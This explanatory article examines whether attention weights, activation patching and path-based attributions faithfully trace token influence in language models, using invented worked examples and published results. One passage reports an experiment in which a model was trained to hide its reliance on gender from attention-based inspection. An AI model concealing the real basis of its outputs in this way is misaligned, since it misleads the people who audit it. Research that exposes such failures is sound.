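# Testing whether traces of influence between tokens in a language model are faithful explanations

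## What it means to trace influence and to call the trace faithful

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It writes by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Tracing influence in such a model means trying to identify which earlier words, or which parts of the network, led it to favor the chosen word over the alternatives. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 methods of explaining language-processing models, most of which produce a list of scores or a diagram. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced its output. The usual test is to intervene, which means deliberately changing the input or an internal state and observing the effect on the output.

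Faithfulness matters most to people who act on the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer who wants to find the misleading feature behind an error. American law requires creditors who turn down a loan to state the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors that went into the decision, including when a model scored the application.

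### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them in terms most of the tracing literature shares. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Much of this research uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its small version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and its largest has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

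Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result. Feedforward blocks do their computing one position at a time, so only the attention heads can move information between positions. Small GPT-2 has 12 of these heads in every layer. At position *i*, a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

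Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $W_{OV}$ is a matrix the head learned in training, and the attention weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one. The condition *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "keys" therefore contains nothing about "cabinet". The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so if the prediction depends on "keys", attention heads must have carried the information there, either directly or through positions in between.

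After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little. Researchers therefore often measure the logit difference, which is one candidate token's logit minus another's. The exponential of this difference is the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2.5 makes the first candidate about 12 times as probable as the second.

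Since the final vector is a sum, the logit difference splits (up to a normalisation step) into one contribution from each head, each feedforward block and the original embedding. These contributions include only what each part adds directly to the output, not its effect through later parts.

### What gets traced

"Influence" covers three different relations. One is the influence of input tokens on the output. Input attribution scores each token's contribution to the prediction, for instance by deleting the token and recording how far the prediction's probability falls, or by computing how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector.

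Influence can also be traced between positions inside the model, such as how much of the vector at "cabinet" in layer 8 came from "keys". Ferrando and colleagues call this context mixing. Attention weights, the obvious measure, are incomplete because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. Also, by layer 8 the vector at a position no longer represents only the token there, so the weight on a position can't be read as the weight on its token.

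The last is the influence of components on each other and, through each other, on the output. Here the trace is a circuit, a subset of the heads and feedforward blocks, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. The connections need their own tests. Suppose head A affects the output and head B takes input from A. A may work only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B merely boosts or dampens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that experiments on whole components cannot distinguish these two arrangements, and that doing so requires intervening on the single path from A to the output.

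### Faithful and plausible

The standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Lyu and colleagues observe that a printout of every weight in the model would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If readers were asked which words they would rely on and then given their own answer as the explanation, they would find it entirely convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

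Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to shade the words of a text by their importance to a model's answer. It actually shades random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking shading and distrust the others, so their decisions improve. A study of user performance would rate the system a success, even though the shading misrepresents what the model relied on. The danger is clearer in their other example, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

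Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to give minimal attention weight to words such as "he" and "she." The model still used gender for its predictions, but anyone who inspected the attention weights would have concluded that it did not.

Jacovi and Goldberg state two rules for testing that follow from this. Human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the correct answers or with human-marked evidence cannot measure it either, because a method should explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. An odd-looking explanation is therefore ambiguous. If a method identifies "the" and "a" as the words a model uses to judge film reviews, the method may be wrong, or the model may have picked up a quirk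 of its training data.

They also argue for measuring how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to be useful loses information, so someone can always find an input on which it fails.

### "The keys to the cabinet"

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, the beginnings of sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and had them predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. The verb should agree with "keys", which is plural, but the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to it. Linguists call such a noun an attractor. A network that always matched the verb to the most recent noun would be right most of the time but would get this sentence wrong.

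Here is how a test of an attribution would run on this phrase. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 9.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| The key to the cabinet | 5.5 | 9.5 | −4.0 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 9.6 | 6.1 | +3.5 |
| The key to the cabinets | 6.4 | 9.2 | −2.8 |

On the original prompt, the difference is 2.5 in favor of "are". Changing "keys" to "key" shifts it by 6.5, to −4.0, which reverses the prediction. Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" instead shifts it by only 1.0 and leaves the prediction the same. The last row tests whether the two effects depend on each other. They hardly do, since changing the subject shifts the difference by 6.3 when the attractor is "cabinets", and changing the attractor shifts it by 1.2 when the subject is "key".

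Suppose that an attribution method assigns scores of 0.60 to "cabinet", 0.20 to "keys", and a total of 0.20 to "The", "to" and "the". It scores "cabinet" three times as high as "keys", but in the intervention "keys" has six and a half times the effect of "cabinet". If the scores are meant to measure support for "are", the sign for "cabinet" is also wrong, because the singular "cabinet" made "are" less likely.

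The only remaining defence of the attribution is that it explains something other than the choice between "are" and "is". If we delete "cabinet" altogether, the prompt becomes "The keys to the", which calls for a noun. The logits of both verbs fall, say to 1.0 for "are" and −1.2 for "is". The logit of "are" has dropped by 8.0, but the logit difference has dropped by only 0.3. So "cabinet" may strongly affect whether a verb comes next while having little effect on which verb it is. Attribution methods that score a single output token mix these two effects together. Contrastive methods, which explain why the model preferred one token to a named alternative, were a response to this problem. An attribution and its test should concern the same contrast, because otherwise a mismatch between them doesn't show that the attribution is unfaithful.

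Readers might well believe an attribution that shades "cabinet" darkest, since people make the same mistake. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) recounts Bock and Miller's finding that speakers who hear "the key to the cabinets" often continue with "are". For some models the attribution would also be correct. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through their training. At first the models preferred "is" almost regardless of the sentence, apparently because it is the more frequent word. Somewhere around training steps 128 to 512, the noun just before the verb began to influence the choice. Accuracy on plural subjects rose sharply, except where a singular attractor followed the subject, and accuracy on singular subjects with a plural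 attractor fell sharply. After that, performance rose in all conditions. The same attribution could therefore be a good account of a model early in training and a bad account of that model later on. Testing it requires intervening on the model in question, because the grammatical rule that favours "keys" doesn't show which word the model used.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-2 with 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. They swapped the number of the subject and computed the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's before and after the swap. Their total effect is the second ratio divided by the first, minus one. The invented swing of 6.5 would give a total effect of exp(6.5) − 1, or about 664. For sentences with the subject next to the verb, they found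 averages between 1,000 and 5,000, which for a single prompt would mean a swing of roughly 6.9 to 8.5 in the logit difference. Adding a phrase like "to the cabinet" made the effect smaller, but whether its noun was singular or plural made no significant difference. GPT-2 therefore behaves much more like the invented table than like the invented attribution.

### Taking a part away, and putting a state back

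Interventions on the input show which words matter. Researchers similarly intervene on internal states to learn which parts of the model matter.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with something neutral such as zeros or an average value, while the model runs on an ordinary input that normally produces the behaviour being studied. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on that component.

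Activation patching uses two runs, a clean run on the original prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and a corrupted run on an altered one, "The key to the cabinet". The researcher saves the internal states of the clean run, starts the corrupted run, overwrites one state with its saved counterpart and lets the model finish. The corrupted run lacks the behaviour without the patch, so if the behaviour comes back, that one state was sufficient to restore it. The state is sufficient only to make up the difference between these two prompts. Whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that a verb is due, is already present in the corrupted run, so the patch can't show where the model handles it. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as the strength of the method. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" isolates how the model handles the landmark, whereas ablating a component disturbs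 everything that the component does.

Activations can also be copied from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call copying from clean to corrupted denoising. Like ablation, noising tests whether the replaced activations are necessary for the model's behavior.

A head can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and the reverse is also possible. In the invented model, copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −4.0 to +1.2, which recovers 5.2 of the 6.5 points that separate the runs, or 80%. Ablating the same head in the clean run lowers the difference only from 2.5 to 2.0. Both results can be right if two heads carry the information about whether the subject is singular or plural and the model needs only one of them. Restoring one head is then enough, and removing one has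 little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. In an AND arrangement, where the output depends on both heads together, restoring one does nothing and removing either breaks the behaviour.

OR arrangements occur in real models. Some heads do almost nothing until a researcher ablates another head, and then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating a head in that setting would show only about 30% of its normal contribution, and a reader could easily mistake the head for a minor component.

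Patching can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours "is", so a patch that merely scrambled the model would push the two logits together and raise the difference from −4.0 to about 0. That would count as restoring 62% of the behaviour, even though the model had recovered none of it. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than other measures, but they advise checking the two logits separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, warns that a patched state may also be incompatible with its new context. It considers the evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and both effects hold on examples that were not used to find the circuit. That standard seems right, though a real circuit can fail the ablation test because of backup heads.

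### One word, several measurements

A published faithfulness score always comes from a particular test, and these tests define success differently. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight of them in a common notation. Some check whether the scores predict how much a change shifts the output. Others check whether the output falls when the top-ranked words are removed, or whether those words are enough on their own to maintain it. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

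Two tests of faithfulness can disagree even on an ordinary model. Suppose a classifier gives the review "Excellent, not bad" a 0.95 probability of being positive (the numbers are again invented). One explanation picks out "excellent" and another picks out "not". On its own, "excellent" scores 0.93 and "not" scores 0.30, so the first explanation does better on a test of whether the chosen word is sufficient for the prediction. But deleting "excellent" leaves "not bad", which scores 0.70, while deleting "not" leaves "Excellent, bad", which scores 0.55, so the second explanation does better on a test of whether the prediction depends on the chosen word. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is based on a wrong definition of faithfulness. Highlighting a word does not specify what the word is supposed to show, and each test is based on a different interpretation.

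Faithfulness tests can often disagree with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such tests to explanations that language models had written for their answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests gave opposite verdicts on 48% of the cases (range 36% to 54%). Written explanations differ from attribution scores, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that two tests can both be called faithfulness tests without measuring the same thing. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which studied the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer, cautions against comparing faithfulness figures across papers that used different classifiers.

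A test can also mislead because of the interventions it uses. Removing a word may leave a string unlike anything in the training text, and the model's reaction to such an out-of-distribution input may reflect only its strangeness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance, if it predicts the effects of those interventions and if training has prepared the model for the inputs they produce. By this definition, swapping "keys" for "key" is a reasonable test of the invented attribution, since both versions are ordinary English. Deleting "keys" is a much more doubtful test because it leaves "The to the cabinet".

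## Whether attention weights explain predictions

Attention weights look like a convenient trace of influence because the model already computes them, and a researcher can display them by shading each word of a text according to its weight. In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested whether these weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, and they disagreed about what the tests showed.

Most of their models were recurrent classifiers, which assign a text to a category, rather than language models. An encoder, usually an LSTM that read the text in both directions, produced a vector $h_t$ at each word position *t*. A single attention layer gave each position a weight $\alpha_t$ and averaged the vectors accordingly. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive, the output layer then computed

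$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. In the right-hand form, each position supplies one number, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and the weights only determine how these numbers average out. Much of the dispute comes down to how many different sets of weights produce the same average.

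### Comparing the weights and replacing them

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on English film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, reading-comprehension questions, and sentence pairs where the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other.

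"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes in a word) and one based on leave-one-out scores (the effect of deleting the word). It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. A tau of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts, and its average did not exceed 0.47 on any dataset.

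Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to arbitrary, which could lower tau. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally higher by more than 0.2. They did not treat either measure as ground truth. The comparison therefore shows that attention disagrees with two measures that mostly agree with each other, but it does not show that attention is wrong.

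Their other experiments changed the attention weights in trained models. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output, even when one word had held a large share. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model gave its highest weight to "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and with these the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive.

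The equation explains why such weights are easy to find. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, and changing their weights leaves the prediction the same as long as the weights are non-negative, sum to one and give the same weighted average of $\theta \cdot h_t$. Many different sets of weights usually meet these conditions. The exception was discharge summaries of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights there did change the prediction, probably because a few words provided most of the evidence.

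### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently asked a narrower question, whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever the encoder has already done to them. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others weighted the words within each sentence and then the sentences, and for these Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence weights.

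They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that they again summed to one, and ran the output layer. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. In the recurrent sentence-weighting models, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing a different sentence at random changed it for 2% to 5%. So a high weight indicates some importance, but in at least 84% of texts neither removal changed the decision.

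Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of the ranking downward until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, few removals should be enough. Trying every subset would have taken too long, so they compared attention with three other orders: a random one, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order but often needed many more than the gradient-based ones. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more.

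This comparison somewhat favours gradients, because they estimate how the decision responds to a change in an attention weight, and the test changes attention weights. But a faithful ranking by attention should predict the result too. The gap remained when Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, counted the share of total weight removed instead of the number of items, to check whether the two rankings differed only among tiny weights. In many cases, the gradient order skipped items with a considerable share of the weight and still changed the decision sooner.

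### Weights that a model can learn

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights after training, separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation of a prediction does not make the first one false.

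Wiegreffe and Pinter reran six of Jain and Wallace's binary classification tasks with LSTMs, and first checked whether the models needed attention. When they gave every position equal weight, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The largest fall was on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the models from different random starting points. On diabetes summaries with a negative label, the weights varied so much between these ordinary models that the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there looked less remarkable.

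For the main test they trained an adversary, a whole new model that had to imitate the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, the training procedure minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary and *b* the original. TVD is the change in the predicted probability, KL measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Wiegreffe and Pinter reported the distance on another scale, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On the four remaining datasets they found adversaries with average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51 that classified as well as the originals. They concluded that learned weights are easy to manipulate,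 but that the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how easy.

The full results are less favourable to attention than this summary suggests. On IMDB reviews, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 scored only 0.690, well below the original's 0.775. How much a trained model's attention weights can vary without lowering its F1 score evidently depends on the task.

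Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the adversaries' weights were as informative as the originals'. They trained a simple model that processed each word in isolation, and they imposed a fixed set of weights on it. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
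| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On both sets of film reviews, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention weights from ordinary training contain some information about which words matter.

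Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment shows that the attention weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. The adversary is a reason to doubt that it did. On IMDB reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original LSTM, even though its attention weights were a poor guide to the useful words. A reader who looked only at the text shaded by those weights would have been badly misled about the evidence in the review. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide plausible explanations, but that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation from it should be cautious given their results.

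### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the weight and $f(x)$ is the vector after the head's learned transformation. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.6 and "keys" a weight of 0.1, and the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 8. Then "the" contributes a vector of length 0.3 and "keys" one of length 0.8, although the weight on "the" is six times as large. However, even a long vector may not affect the choice between "are" and "is", since it may raise both logits equally.

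The encoder causes a separate problem by mixing information between positions before the attention layer assigns its weights. If an LSTM has spread the information that a review is negative across all positions, $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about the same at each one, and almost any set of weights gives the same prediction. Both critical papers contain evidence for this. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processed each word separately, the average tau between attention and gradients on IMDB reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. When Serrano and Smith let the encoder combine only neighbouring words, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better.

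Every layer of a transformer adds to this mixing, and two later methods, attention rollout and attention flow, combine the weights of all layers to account for it. The figures from 2019 do not carry over directly to large language models. Those classifiers had one attention layer just before the output and mostly chose from two to ten categories, whereas GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,200 attention heads and chooses from tens of thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith warned that almost any change might alter a language model's top choice, which would make their test too crude. According to Serrano, later studies of transformers have also had mixed results. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to repair attention as an explanation and cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers should bother when other importance measures already exist.

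### Attention heads that match grammar

Attention weights may still help researchers find components worth testing. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, with three text-generating models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. They used English web text annotated with grammatical dependencies, which are labelled links between words. In "He sat on the chair", one dependency links "sat" to "chair" and another links "chair" to "on". Sashida and colleagues also treated the two-step path from "sat" to "on" as a unit.

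For each word, Sashida and colleagues identified the word at or before it to which an attention head assigned the most weight, and checked whether the annotation linked the two. In GPT-2 XL, the best head for single links like "sat"–"chair" found 41% of them, and the best head for paths like "sat"–"on" found 71%. A preposition often comes right after its verb, so a head that always favoured the previous word would do well on these paths without tracking any grammar. When adjacent words were excluded, the best score for the paths fell to 57%, still well above the single links, and the same was true of the other two models. For paths that involve a conjunction such as "and", the lead over single links disappeared in all three models, so part of the original match was due to closeness.

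Even a perfect match would show only that a head's weights resemble an annotator's diagram. To test whether the models used these heads, Sashida and colleagues flattened the heads' attention. They kept the weight on the first token unchanged, because language models often give it a disproportionate share whatever the text, and divided the rest equally among the other available positions. They then measured accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a minimally different ungrammatical one, and on LAMBADA, which tests whether it can predict a word that depends on the wider passage.

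In GPT-2 XL, flattening the 10% of heads that best matched the "sat"–"chair" links lowered accuracy by 1.35 percentage points on BLiMP and 4.70 on LAMBADA. For the 10% that best matched the "sat"–"on" paths, the drops were 4.81 and 25.17 points. Flattening either group lowered accuracy more than flattening the same number of random heads. Results were similar for most other relations and models, but on LAMBADA the difference between matched and random heads was smaller in Llama 3 8B. For loosely attached clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", flattening the matched heads lowered accuracy no more than flattening random heads.

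The intervention therefore provides evidence, which the match alone cannot, that the models' output depends on how these heads distribute their attention. It does not establish that the heads matter because of grammar. Flattening the path-matching heads in GPT-2 XL affected LAMBADA about five times as much as BLiMP, which suggests that these heads do much more than track grammatical links, or that flattening so many heads disrupts the model's use of context in general. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to some extent, since the model did not learn to produce the flattened weights. The best-matching heads in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B also tended to be in early layers, whereas the random groups came from the whole model. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from disturbing early layers, and a comparison with non-matching heads from the same layers would show how much.

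## Paths through attention, tested by replacing words

In a transformer, every layer mixes information between positions, so one layer's attention weights are not enough to trace influence. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways of following the weights back through all the layers to the input tokens. Both need only the attention weights from one ordinary run of the model. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, October 2026) introduced another method and tested all three by replacing words in the prompt.

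### The attention graph

The three methods use the same graph. It has one node for each input token and one for each token position after each layer. An edge runs from position *j* in one layer to position *i* in the next if *i* can read *j*, which under the causal mask means *j* ≤ *i*. The weight of the edge is

$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{\ell}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\big)$$

Here $A^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the attention weight of position *i* on position *j* in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. The $\delta$ term represents the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Dividing by two makes the weights entering a node sum to one. It also assumes that the residual stream and the attention heads contribute equally in every layer.

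Many paths may lead from an input token to the last position after the last layer. Each path has one edge per layer, and the methods differ in how they combine the paths.

Attention rollout treats an edge weight as the share of information that passes along the edge. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products.

Attention flow treats attention weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow from it to the last position without exceeding the capacity of any edge. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge allows, and paths that share an edge share its capacity.

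RIFT treats the graph as an electrical network in which an edge of weight *c* has resistance 1/*c*. It adds up the resistances along each path, keeps the path with the smallest total and takes the inverse:

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{P}\sum_{e \in P}\frac{1}{c_e}\Big)^{-1}$$

where *P* ranges over the paths from token *s* to the last position. One weak edge spoils a path, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum.

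### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose a two-layer model has read "Old keys often" and is about to predict a verb. The attention weights are invented. In layer 1, "keys" has a weight of 0.8 on "Old" and 0.2 on itself, while "often" has weights of 0.4 on "Old", 0.2 on "keys" and 0.4 on itself. In layer 2, the weights of "often" are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. "Old" can read only itself. Adding the $\delta$ term and halving gives these edge weights:

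| Edge into | From "Old" | From "keys" | From "often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Old", layer 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
| "keys", layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| "often", layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "often", layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Six paths lead to "often" after layer 2:

| Starting token | Position after layer 1 | Product of weights | Sum of resistances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1.00 + 10.00 = 11.00 |
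| Old | keys | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 2.50 + 3.33 = 5.83 |
| Old | often | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 5.00 + 1.67 = 6.67 |
| keys | keys | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 1.67 + 3.33 = 5.00 |
| keys | often | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 10.00 + 1.67 = 11.67 |
| often | often | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1.43 + 1.67 = 3.10 |

Rollout adds up the products, which gives 0.34 for "Old", 0.24 for "keys" and 0.42 for "often". RIFT inverts the smallest resistance for each token, which gives 0.17, 0.20 and 0.32. RIFT ranks "keys" above "Old" because the best path from "keys" is stronger than any path from "Old", but rollout reverses that order because "Old" has three paths and "keys" has two. Attention flow also ranks "Old" higher, with 0.6 compared to 0.4 for "keys". We can't tell from the graph alone which ranking is faithful.

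### Why adding up paths favours early tokens

Under the causal mask, a path can only stay at its position or move towards the end of the text. Earlier tokens therefore have more paths. In a model with *L* layers, the number of paths from position *s* to the last position *t* is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

With two layers this gives 3, 2 and 1, as in the example. With 28 layers, the number in three of the four models that Jin and colleagues tested, it grows very fast:

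| Distance from the last position | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 406 |
| 10 | about 350 million |
| 100 | about 3 × 10²⁷ |

If all edges had the same weight, rollout would score a token 100 positions back about 10²⁶ times as high as the second-to-last token. Attention flow would score it about 50 times as high, and RIFT would score both the same. Real edge weights are unequal, but Jin and colleagues found that early tokens still have an advantage. They cut off the graphs of two models after different numbers of layers and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each ranking and closeness to the end of the prompt. A correlation of 1 means that tokens closer to the end always rank higher, and −1 means the reverse. For rollout, the correlation was 0.59 with two layers and −0.66 with all 28.

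Attention flow scores can depend on the last layer's weights alone. All flow enters the last position through last-layer edges, and a token's flow can use only those that start at its own position or later. An earlier token can use all of these edges and others too. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow filled these edges, so a token's score was the sum of the last-layer weights on the edges available to it, and the weights in the other 27 layers made no difference.

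Abnar and Zuidema foresaw this bias. They warned that in models with a causal mask, rollout and flow would both favour early tokens unless researchers first normalised for how many positions each token can attend to. Their own tests were mainly on a six-layer encoder in which every position could attend to every other, and which predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown word" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The raw attention weights in the last layer correlated with these changes at 0.29, rollout at 0.71 and flow at 0.70.

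Metzger, Siber and colleagues tried to normalise attention flow in this way in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022). They sensibly required all tokens to score the same when all edges have the same weight. However, their printed divisor is 1 + (*O* − (*n* − *m*)) − *m*, where *m* is the token's position. The two *m*'s cancel, so the formula divides every token's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. With equal weights, attention flow is proportional to *t* − *s* + 1, so dividing by that would meet the condition.

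Another defence of attention flow is that it yields Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a game. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the resulting attributions are not unique. Metzger and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum, but they acknowledged that this makes the result trivial. Either way, the payoff is flow through a graph of attention weights, so dividing it fairly would not show which tokens changed the model's output.

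### Whether early tokens really matter more

Early tokens do have more paths in the model itself, so the bias might be partly correct. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, derived an upper limit on how sensitive the last position can be to each input token. With attention weights held fixed, the limit is a weighted sum over the same paths, but it doesn't measure how much influence a token actually has. They also asked Gemini 1.5 to copy one digit from a long sequence of ones containing a single zero. It copied the zero more reliably when the zero was at the start than at the end, where it was already making mistakes at 300 digits.

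Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured average influence by position in ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They mainly measured how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in each token's vector, averaged over many texts of 256 tokens. The first and the most recent tokens often had more influence than the tokens between them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports the same U-shaped pattern in a small Qwen2 model within its first 100 training steps, and attributes it to the architecture.

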